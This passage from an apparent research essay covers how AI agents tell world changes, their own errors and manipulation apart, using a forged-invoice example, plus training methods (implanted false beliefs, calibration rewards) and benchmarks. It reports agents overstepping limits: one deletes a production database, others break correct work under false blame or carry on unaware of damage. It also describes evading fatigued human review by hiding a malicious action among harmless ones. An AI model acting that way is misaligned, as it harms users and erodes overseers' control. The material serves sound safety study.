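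Investigators in Illinois made the opposite mistake in 2011. After a water pump failed, a repairman checked the records and found a login from Russia under the name of a contractor, Jim Mimlitz. A state intelligence center reported a cyber intrusion. Mimlitz had logged in five months earlier, while on vacation in Russia, because the water district had asked him to look at some data. He told the Associated Press (2011) that a quick phone call would have cleared the matter up. Instead, the US government sent a team to inspect the site. The team and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion, according to the *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) by ICS-CERT, the government's emergency team for industrial systems. An agent should make a quick, informative check before it starts a larger investigation.

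### Deciding whether to check again

A further check is worthwhile if it can improve the decision by more than it costs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule to decide when an agent should ask its user a question:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The urgent email in the earlier example had a 62% probability of being fraudulent. Suppose the invoice is for $10,000, paying a thief loses all of it, and refusing an honest supplier costs $1,000. Without another check, refusing has an expected cost of about $385, compared with about $6,150 for paying. If the agent has someone call the supplier and then follows the answer, the expected cost falls to about $142, so the call is worth up to about $243. For a $100 invoice with all costs reduced in proportion, the call would be worth only about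 $2.43, probably less than the caller's time.

A check is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. The payment history, for example, helps the agent decide whether to trace old payments, but not whether to pay this invoice. The new account belongs to the supplier whether the old number is outdated or was never right, so the agent can pay after the phone call and investigate the history later.

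Dong and colleagues tested their rule with two language models in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The rule's calculation also covered only the next question, so it could miss the value of two checks that are useful only together. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores agents on problems where a solver can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, so the scoring doesn't rely on a model's estimates.

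Waiting can also be a check if more evidence is likely to arrive. In the oilfield study, a six-hour delay lowered the average cost from 3.18 to 2.56 with equal weights, but those figures assign no cost to the delay itself. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that waiting would stop being worthwhile if a continuing attack added more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of cost an hour, depending on the assumptions. If the 60-unit total for a missed attack built up evenly, the operator should decide at once if that total would be reached in less than five to eleven days.

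An agent can make waiting safer by limiting the harm first, for example by suspending payments to the new account while it waits for the supplier's answer. It should also work out for itself how much harm a delay would do. A thief may demand payment today, but if the contract allows 30 days and the invoice is only a week old, waiting until tomorrow would do very little harm.

### Taking steps the agent can undo

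An agent that is unsure of the cause should prefer steps it can reverse. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an agent that encountered a credential mismatch while working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, without stopping to ask. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, this removed the company's production database and backups and caused a 30-hour outage. Deleting the volume wasn't a sensible response, whether the credentials were outdated, wrong or altered.

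*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a permanent loss. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so an agent can't be relied on to notice damage and undo it.

The researchers therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also saves earlier versions and shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted users less.

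An agent can also act on the part of a task that isn't in doubt. For the invoice, it might:

- confirm that the goods arrived and the amount is right
- prepare the payment without sending it
- save the new account number as unconfirmed and keep the old one
- continue paying other suppliers.

The agent has lost little time if the new account proves genuine, and has sent the thief no money if it proves fraudulent. Some steps cannot be undone, though. Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody can "unread" a leaked password, so an agent needs to be surer before it shares a secret than before it edits a draft.

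### Asking a person without exhausting them

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which an agent should hand a decision to an expert if its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss caused by asking. This is better than passing every uncertain case to a person, who may know no more than the agent. A clerk who has only the same email can't judge the account number much better than the agent, but the supplier's accountant can.

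A stronger model is sometimes a cheaper reviewer to try first. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. The larger model may correct a mistake in reasoning, but if the problem is a convincing forgery, it needs new evidence too.

Some people object that frequent requests will exhaust reviewers until they approve everything, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product,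 and the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, might have been more careful if they had more to lose.

Reviewers in real projects also seem to become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise in approvals.

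If a human reviewer's fatigue is severe enough, it can be safer for the agent to ask about fewer actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 actions reliably and then becomes steadily less accurate. When the agent asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of actions, 42% got through. In a second simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time if the agent asked about most routine actions, but never if it asked about only 26% of them. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the best rate of asking for a real reviewer could be quite different.

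Review quality can also change the choice in the oilfield example. The study's cost table assumes that an analyst resolves 95% of attacks. With the worked case's probabilities, review has the lowest expected cost only if that figure is above about 84%. If it were 13.6%, like the testers' rate, the expected cost of review would rise to 18.6, which is higher than even that of maintenance. An analyst investigating one alarm would probably do much better than a programmer clicking through permission requests, but an agent shouldn't assume that human checks stay equally reliable no matter how often it asks for them.

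The evidence on fatigue is therefore a good reason not to ask about everything, but it doesn't justify leaving every decision to the agent. An agent can consider a reviewer's workload when deciding whether to ask, so that a small surprise waits or goes into a daily summary while a large doubtful payment still gets attention. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) takes a similar approach to bank fraud, assigning cases based on both the cost of errors and the limits on reviewers' time.

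Clear reports also make better use of that time. Security analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) needed alarms they could interpret and act on. A permission request that shows only a command is often hard to judge, because the command may not reveal what it will change. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans and permission requests involve different decisions, but the gap suggests people engage more when they can see what the agent is trying to do.

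Agents often fail to report conflicts they have noticed, so it helps to give them a standard form for doing so. A useful report says what the agent observed, what it expected, what it has checked, and what it needs the person to do. For the invoice, it might read:

> The latest invoice from Harlow Castings, for $18,400, lists a bank account ending in 4417. The account in our records is different and has received eleven payments without problems. The sender of the email wants payment today, but under the contract we have until Friday. Fraud is the most likely explanation (about 60%), followed by a real change of account (about 30%). Payment is on hold. Could you call the supplier on the number in the 2021 contract and ask which account we should pay? If nobody replies by noon on Thursday, the payment will stay on hold and the finance manager will receive this report.

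Reviewers are sometimes away or busy, so an agent that treated silence as approval would pay the thief whenever nobody read the report in time.

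## Training an agent to find the cause

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which has an agent attempt many tasks and makes rewarded behavior more likely. For the doubtful invoice, the simplest reward would be one point for the right payment decision. An agent that refused to pay a thief would earn the point whether it had called the supplier, misread the account number or refused every new account. It would earn nothing extra for finding the cause, although it needs to know the cause to decide what else to do.

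A developer could instead give the agent surprises with known causes and score the probabilities it assigns to the possible causes. Researchers have tried several parts of this proposal, such as implanting false beliefs and rewarding calibrated confidence, but none of the studies described here trained an agent on world change, its own error and manipulation together.

### Why one kind of example is not enough

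An agent that meets only one cause in training may learn to assume that cause every time. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed how this happens with persuasion. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was right and how many right answers followed from it, then trained models to prefer the replies that scored higher. The examples taught models both to keep a right answer under pressure and to give up a wrong one.

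The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B on examples of resisting persuasion, examples of accepting it, or a balanced mix. They then argued for false claims and recorded how often the model adopted them. In a separate test, they responded to the model's trivia answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | False claims adopted | Trivia accuracy before the challenge | Trivia accuracy after it |
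|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Resistance training worked best against false claims, but in a test where half of the arguments were right, models trained this way also rejected good corrections. Balanced training did best on that test, with an average accuracy of 63.9% across three models, compared with 48.9% without training. Resistance training also lowered the 70B model's accuracy before anyone had challenged it, though by very different amounts in the three training runs.

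The balanced models mostly decided by plausibility, switching when they gave the proposed answer a high probability and their own a low one. That works for trivia but not for account numbers, because one account number is no more plausible than another. The training also taught models only whether to change an answer. A model can accept a correction without identifying whether the world has changed or its answer was wrong from the start.

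*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) addresses the same problem for documents. It compares methods that use a model's confidence in its own answer and in the context, and scores them separately on true and false contexts. Both scores are necessary because a model that always accepted the context would score perfectly on the true ones. The problem persisted in the 2026 tests by Wallat and colleagues, where GPT-OSS-120B accepted false updates almost as often as true ones.

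### Building episodes with a hidden cause

To train an agent to find the cause of a surprising observation, a developer needs many *episodes*, which are complete attempts at a task in a simulated workplace. The developer can keep the observation the same across episodes and vary its hidden cause. In every row of this table, the agent receives the same invoice with the same unexpected account number.

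| Hidden cause | Account the supplier gives by phone | Earlier payments | Did the supplier send the invoice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World change: the supplier has moved its account | The new one | Arrived | Yes |
| Own error: the record was always wrong | The new one | Bounced | Yes |
| Manipulation: a thief forged the invoice | The old one | Arrived | No |
| Innocent fault: the supplier's bookkeeper pasted the wrong number | The old one | Arrived | Yes |

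The agent can't find the cause by studying the invoice, so it has to use the phone and the payment records. If the forged invoices were all urgent in tone and the genuine ones all calm, the agent would probably learn to judge by tone instead.

The agent should also have to choose which checks to run. If the simulation always provided the supplier's answer, the agent would learn to interpret that answer but not to call the supplier for it. In some episodes the call should go unanswered, so that the agent learns to hold the payment and report that it is still unsure.

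Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used missing evidence in a similar way in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their training questions required facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to judge how much the remaining text could support.

Every such episode is staged, so training could also teach the agent to assume, as Mythos 5 did, that nothing around it is real. To discourage this, the developer can penalize actions that would be harmful in a real company and give no credit for the explanation that the company is simulated.

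### Implanting a false belief

A developer can easily create an agent's error in a file by swapping two digits. Creating one in the model's parametric knowledge is harder, because it requires a claim that was never true but that the model accepts. The developer could collect the model's existing mistakes, but these may not fit the observation that has to stay constant. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* lets the developer choose the mistake by further training the model on invented documents that present a false claim as true.

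In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach models false claims, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they first wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true. A language model then turned the description into varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

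They tested how deep the beliefs went by checking whether a model used the claim in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it defended the claim when challenged. They also checked whether the model's internal activity when processing the claim resembled its activity for true statements. They compared the method with putting the claim in the prompt and with editing a few of the model's weights. Prompted models used the claim but often gave it up when challenged, and weight editing generally failed to produce a coherent belief.

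Beliefs that models learned from synthetic documents usually survived a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and longer reasoning also made little difference. An agent with such a belief is therefore unlikely to find its error just by thinking harder, so it has a reason to learn to look for outside evidence.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that developers can't assume a model believes what they tried to implant. A developer should therefore question the model in several ways, without giving it tools, before labelling an episode as the agent's own error.

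The agent might also learn to recognize implanted beliefs by traces the training leaves, which would not help it find natural mistakes. Slocum and colleagues could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements in a model's internal activity, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Plausible claims are therefore better to implant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that using fewer synthetic documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, also reduces the traces.

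When Slocum and colleagues gave a model a search result that contradicted its implanted false belief, the model often accepted the correction, as it should when the error is its own. But false search results swayed the original model, whose belief was true, to a similar extent. A developer who trained an agent only on episodes in which it was wrong would therefore reward it for believing whatever it found. Each of these episodes needs a counterpart in which the agent's belief is true and somebody has planted a false search result.

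Training will probably correct the implanted false beliefs. After a few rewards for discovering that cakes don't bake at 450°F, the model may simply have learned the right temperature. The developer would then need to keep implanting new false beliefs, and synthetic document fine-tuning normally requires another training run for each set.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this drawback. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, and before each document they stated its claim in a marked part of the prompt. The developer can then put a new claim there, and the model should treat it as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new claims, the model did so 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000.

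These beliefs held up less well under challenge than those from a separate training run, so an agent might drop one just because someone objected. The false claim also remains in the prompt, where the agent could find it, while a real false memory leaves no trace in the context. The method may be more useful for producing many rough episodes than for testing whether an agent can uncover a deeply held mistake.

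Implanting beliefs one after another in the same model can also make it forget the earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model twenty invented facts in turn, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used varied examples, it answered 46% correctly. The result depended on how they taught the later facts, while the method used for the earlier fact had no clear effect. A developer should therefore retest every implanted belief just before using it.

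### Rewarding honest probabilities

The developer knows the hidden cause of each episode, so the agent's report can earn a score. An extension of the Brier score to several causes gives this penalty:

penalty = sum over causes of (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the actual cause and 0 for the others. Suppose the cause was manipulation and the agent reported 20% for world change, 10% for own error and 70% for manipulation. Its penalty is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. If it had been certain of world change, the penalty would be 1² + 0² + 1² = 2, the highest possible.

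An agent minimizes its average penalty by reporting the probabilities that the evidence supports. After the urgent email in the earlier example, those probabilities were 31% for world change, 8% for own error and 62% for fraud. Reporting them gives an expected penalty of about 0.52. Claiming certainty of fraud, the most probable cause, would raise it to 0.77.

This penalty also rewards useful checks. If the agent has someone call the supplier before it reports, its expected penalty falls from 0.52 to about 0.17. Replying to the suspicious email would get a yes whatever the cause, so if the agent does only that, its expected penalty stays at 0.52. But the agent could also lower its penalty with checks that wouldn't change any decision, so the developer should add to the penalty for the time and money each check takes.

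The agent will also learn how common each cause is in training. Suppose the causes are equally common in training, and an agent correctly reports 30% for world change, 10% for own error and 60% for manipulation. At a company where the causes occur in the ratio 4:1:1, it should report 63%, 5% and 32% on the same evidence. A developer could vary the ratio between training episodes and give the agent records it can use to estimate the ratio.

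Damani and colleagues tested a simpler reward of this kind. Their model gave one answer and its confidence q, and received:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the questions with missing paragraphs, then tested it on more such questions and on six unfamiliar sets of questions. The table compares it with the same model trained only on whether its answers were right. ECE is the expected calibration error (lower is better).

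| Training | Familiar questions: accuracy | Familiar questions: ECE | Unfamiliar questions: accuracy | Unfamiliar questions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, training that rewarded only correct answers made calibration worse, while training that also rewarded calibration cut the calibration error roughly in half, to 0.21. That error is still large, so an agent trained on invoices may not be well calibrated when it starts reading sensor data.

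Telling the model to reason about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. On familiar questions, the model rewarded for right answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34 when given that instruction. The model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.09, even when told to skip such reasoning.

The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. Damani and colleagues show that adding it to a reward for right answers can encourage deliberate errors. If a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, using natural logarithms. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. Under the Brier reward, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberate error still earns 0.

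Damani and colleagues scored confidence in a single answer partly because a question can have too many possible answers to list. They found that on unfamiliar questions, a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. In attribution there are only a handful of possible causes, so a developer can require the agent to give a probability for each, with the total equal to 100%. Whether this would produce calibrated attribution is untested.

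### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

An agent can also learn from examples of good reasoning. In a simulated episode, the developer sets how common each cause is and how likely each check is to give each result, so a program can use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probability of each cause after every check. The agent can then learn to match these probabilities.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested such imitation on a task without deception. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three new flights to a simulated customer, then sees which one the customer wanted. It has to infer how much the customer cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers trained one set of models on the customers' actual choices and another on the recommendations of a program that used Bayes'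 rule.

The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B. Nobody trained these versions on hotels or shopping.

| Training | Flights after one round | Flights after five rounds | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Customers' actual choices | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian recommendations | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The Bayesian program's recommendations were better training material than the right answers, even though the program was right only 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Qiu and colleagues had expected this because they thought its best guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain and update as evidence arrived. Early in a conversation, the user's actual choice often depends on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to learn. The label "fraud" has the same drawback at the start of an episode. Before any checks,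 the agent should perhaps learn to give fraud a probability of 17%, even if a thief did send that invoice.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) then examined what these models had learned. Gemma's choices matched the Bayesian program's 84% of the time after Bayesian training and 69% after training on actual choices. The researchers could also read estimates of the customer's preferences from both models' internal activity. The Bayesian-trained model's estimates were closer to the program's, and transferring them into the other model improved that model's choices, though not to the same level. This is evidence that Bayesian training changed how the model represents and uses uncertain beliefs, as well as its answers.

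The flight task leaves out much of what makes attribution difficult. The simulated customer never lies or changes preferences. The assistant also receives its evidence automatically, so it doesn't learn which check to make. The transfer to shopping is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model trained on honest customers could reason well about a forger.

### Keeping changing facts outside the weights

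A developer might hope to avoid some surprises by training the agent on each new fact along with its date. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues tried this with a small model in *Engram Injection* (2026). In one of their examples, a user prefers Boston and later switches to Seattle. The model is given only the question and a numerical code for the time, and it should answer "Boston" for times before the switch and "Seattle" for times after it.

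The researchers stored the facts in a small set of added weights. In early tests, the model recalled 92 of 100 facts. Another test used 100 changed facts and times the model had seen in training. The model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 95% of cases after the change, and gave the old answer the higher probability in 99% of cases before it. These comparisons didn't require the model to produce the right answer.

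A stricter test used 62 pairs of questions, one about a time before a change and one about a time after, at an interval the researchers had kept out of training. The trained model got no pair right. The original model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its context, and all 62 when a search tool supplied four dated records. The trained model had learned facts without learning when each applied. Larger models or other methods might do better, but giving the model dated records already works.

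Training should therefore teach an agent that pays invoices to consult and update dated records, while the account numbers stay in the company's files. When a supplier changes bank accounts, the company can then add one line to those files instead of retraining the model.

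## Testing whether an agent finds the right cause

A developer who has trained an agent on hidden causes needs to know whether it finds them or has only learned which decisions earn points. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, showed that an agent can cure a fault without identifying it. They gave agents simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. The agents could raise, lower or block genes and watch the effects, then had to name the fault and propose a cure. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured every one, but Opus named the right fault in only 55% and Sonnet in 35%.

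### Matched episodes and controls

The developer can also test an agent by writing new episodes like the training ones in which one invoice has several possible causes. Each set has one version for each of the four hidden causes, so an agent that always gives the same answer will be right in only one version.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test for question answering. The test would pair one question with true updates, plausible false updates and insufficient evidence, then count how often a model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't.

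The test also needs controls, which catch an agent that is too quick to see a problem, blame itself or claim certainty.

| Control | What happens | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | The invoice shows the account number on file | Pay |
| Irrelevant change | The supplier has a new address but the same account | Update the address and pay |
| False blame | A colleague wrongly says that the agent entered the wrong account number | Keep the record and ask for evidence |
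| No decisive evidence | Nobody answers the phone and the payment records are missing | Hold the payment and report the uncertainty |

Some published tests already use such controls. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) counts false alarms in runs where nothing has changed, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) pairs changes that make an action wrong with changes that don't.

The developer should also confirm that the agent could have identified the cause in each of the other episodes. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible experiment and found that for 7 of their 60 organisms, no experiment could distinguish the true fault from an alternative. An agent shouldn't lose points for missing the cause in such cases.

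### Scoring each step

An agent can fail at any of four steps, so each needs its own score.

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The share of surprises the agent reports, and the share of controls in which it reports a problem needlessly |
| Attribution | The penalty on its probabilities for the causes, as in training |
| Choice of check | The share of its checks that could separate the causes still in question, compared with checks chosen at random |
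| Action | The cost of what it did, given the true cause |

Noticing an anomaly is easy to confuse with identifying its cause. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) credits an agent with detecting a false tool result if it mentions a conflict, an implausible value, an outdated source or a possible tool error, so an agent could earn credit while getting the cause wrong, for example by calling a forged account number a typing mistake. Noticing is still worth scoring, because agents often fail at it. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments before and after a real change in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6%.

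Gogleva and colleagues found that the agents they studied chose experiments only slightly better than chance. In cases where the evidence could identify the cause, 24.1% of the agents' experiments could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen experiments. The agents still ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

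To find out why, the researchers gave models complete records of past investigations. Models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the record listed two competing causes and what each predicted, but 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. Testers can look for this weakness by asking the agent, before each check, what result it expects under each cause.

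*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) instead found that almost all failures came from gathering inadequate evidence, and hardly any from failing to resolve conflicting evidence. It tested thirteen models in 3,802 episodes, with a limited budget for observations and experiments. The two studies used different tasks, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for invoices and should score an agent on both gathering evidence and resolving conflicts in it.

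### Reading a table of true and stated causes

The next table shows invented results for 100 episodes of each kind. The rows show the true cause, and the columns show the cause the agent considered most likely. A full test would add a row for innocent faults.

| True cause | World change | Own error | Manipulation | Undecided | No problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World change | 80 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
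| Own error | 36 | 52 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Manipulation | 4 | 1 | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| Nothing wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 |

The agent named the right cause in 222 of the 300 surprising episodes (74%), but it mistook 36 of its 100 errors for real changes, which is a serious weakness. In those cases, it probably called the supplier but never opened the payment history.

The agent also accused eight suppliers that had really moved their accounts. The developer should check whether those eight invoices have something in common, such as urgent wording. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) makes this easier in simulated security logs by labelling each kind of innocent activity that resembles an attack, so researchers can trace every false accusation to the kind of activity that triggered it.

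Mistaking a forgery for a real change happened only four times, but it may be the most expensive mistake in the table.

### When manipulation is rarer than in the test

Manipulation causes 100 of the 300 surprising episodes in this test. The agent detects 90 of those 100 and wrongly reports manipulation in 10 (5%) of the other 200, so 90 of its 100 reports of manipulation are correct.

Now suppose that manipulation causes only 1% of surprises in deployment. Out of 10,000 surprises, 100 are manipulation, and the agent detects 90 of them. It also wrongly blames manipulation for 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 accusations, or about 15%, are correct, even though its detection and false accusation rates are the same as in the test.

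For 90% of accusations to be correct at this rate, the agent could make false accusations in only about 0.1% of honest cases. Even if the agent made no false accusations in testing, the developer would need about 3,000 honest episodes to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%. With 10 false accusations in 200 honest episodes, as in the table, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%, so between 9% and 27% of accusations in deployment would be correct.

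*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors of planted instructions and found false alarm rates on harmless tool results ranging from zero to over 90%. One detector gave its highest score to a message that read only "Password updated."

The real rate of manipulation is often unknown. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts label Google search results for 458 queries and found outdated information behind 62 conflicts and misinformation behind only five. They suggest that misinformation is rare among top search results, but they chose queries from collections likely to produce conflicts, so the counts don't show how often each problem occurs in ordinary searches. Forged invoices may be behind a much larger share of bank account changes. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation for several plausible rates.

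The calculation also assumes that the agent accuses as readily in deployment as in the test. The developer can check this by running the episodes with two different mixes of causes, each with matching records, and seeing whether the agent accuses more readily under one mix than the other.

### What existing benchmarks cover

None of the benchmarks described here scores an agent on recognizing a change in the world, its own error and manipulation together. POTEMKIN, for example, focuses on false tool results, while WikiRecentChanges and the benchmark by Phukan and colleagues focus on facts that change.

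*ConflictBank* has over seven million claims with supporting text, but the changes in its "temporal" conflicts are invented. It creates misinformation by replacing part of a true fact with something false, and it creates temporal conflicts the same way but adds future dates, as in a claim that Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035. The main score is the share of answers that follow the model's memory rather than the altered claim, excluding answers that follow neither. A model can get any score without identifying why its memory and the claim disagree.

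Cattan and colleagues asked models to name the type of conflict, choosing from no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time. However, only five cases were misinformation, so a model that never chose that label would lose only about one percentage point of accuracy. The label also covers honest mistakes, such as a wrong release date for a television series. Telling models the correct type raised the share of appropriate responses by 24 percentage points on average.

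Newer tests have other gaps. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included both outdated and false sources. GPT-5 correctly answered 68.0% of the questions about conflicts over time and 61.5% of those with misinformation, but the score depends only on the model's answer, not on whether it identified the type of conflict. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) mixes tool errors and planted instructions with normal runs and tests whether agents handle them safely.

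*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) comes closest to the scoring proposed here. Its 350 scenarios involve robots and sensors, whose reports may be outdated or unreliable. After each report, the benchmark compares the model's belief with a calculated probability, and it scores contradictions, actions and explanations separately. The scenarios don't include attackers or errors by the agent itself.

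An agent's score on one kind of task may not predict its score on another. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the facts the same and changed what the model had to do with them. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore a passage and answer from memory, it was right 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly. When models only had to copy an answer from the passage, contradictions made little difference. An agent that will pay invoices should therefore be tested on invoices, with the tools it will use at work.

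### Whether the stated cause moved the agent

An agent may name the right cause but act for another reason. For example, it might say it held a payment because the supplier denied owning the account, when it would have held payment on any urgent invoice. A matched episode in which the supplier confirms the account can reveal this. If the agent still holds the payment, the supplier's answer probably wasn't the deciding factor.

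The developer can also edit one piece of evidence and rerun the agent, as Anthropic did after its security incidents. In a simpler version, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each of several documents contributed to an answer, then removed one. Removing the document with the largest estimated contribution lowered the answer's probability much more than removing the one with the smallest. For longer tasks, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides annotated runs for testing methods that trace an agent's actions to earlier parts of its work.

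Written reasoning is weaker evidence. Wallat and colleagues found that models could reason about change with little effect on their answers. Mao, Qian and colleagues found a similar gap between reasoning and action in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026). In each of their 365 tasks, an agent finishes its work correctly, and then a message wrongly blames that work for a later problem. The agent cannot get the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave its work unchanged and ask for evidence.

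In one task, a manager blamed a website's valid security certificate for a fault. The agent recognized that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the certificate's setting would cut off secure access to the site, but it removed the setting anyway. Across 14 models, false blame led to damage in up to 60% of runs, and stronger models often caused damage after finding evidence that their work was right. Someone who read only their reasoning about the evidence might have expected them to leave the work alone.

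An explanation can also describe an agent's belief accurately but miss what caused the belief. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), an attacker shifted an agent's reading by 600 megawatts. A language model's explanation matched the agent's resulting belief but did not indicate that the reading was false.

Researchers can look for conflicts more directly with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told small Llama 3 models that a Python function or operator no longer existed, then asked them for code. They used probes to predict whether the code would follow this statement or the model's memory. The probes did well on the kind of task they were trained on. Probes trained on trivia did no better than chance on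 code (about 50%), except in a few layers of the largest model, where accuracy reached 80.65%.

These probes detect which source a model will follow, not whether that source is right. The researchers invented the removals, so the results don't show whether a probe could tell a true notice from a false one.

Yang and colleagues trained probes that distinguished contradictory documents from consistent ones. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most types of conflict in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. But the model correctly answered only 19.5% of the questions about temporal conflicts and 27.5% of those with misinformation. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about a conflict that the model fails to resolve. Neither study tested whether a probe could distinguish between a change in the world, the model's own error and manipulation.

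### What can make the results misleading

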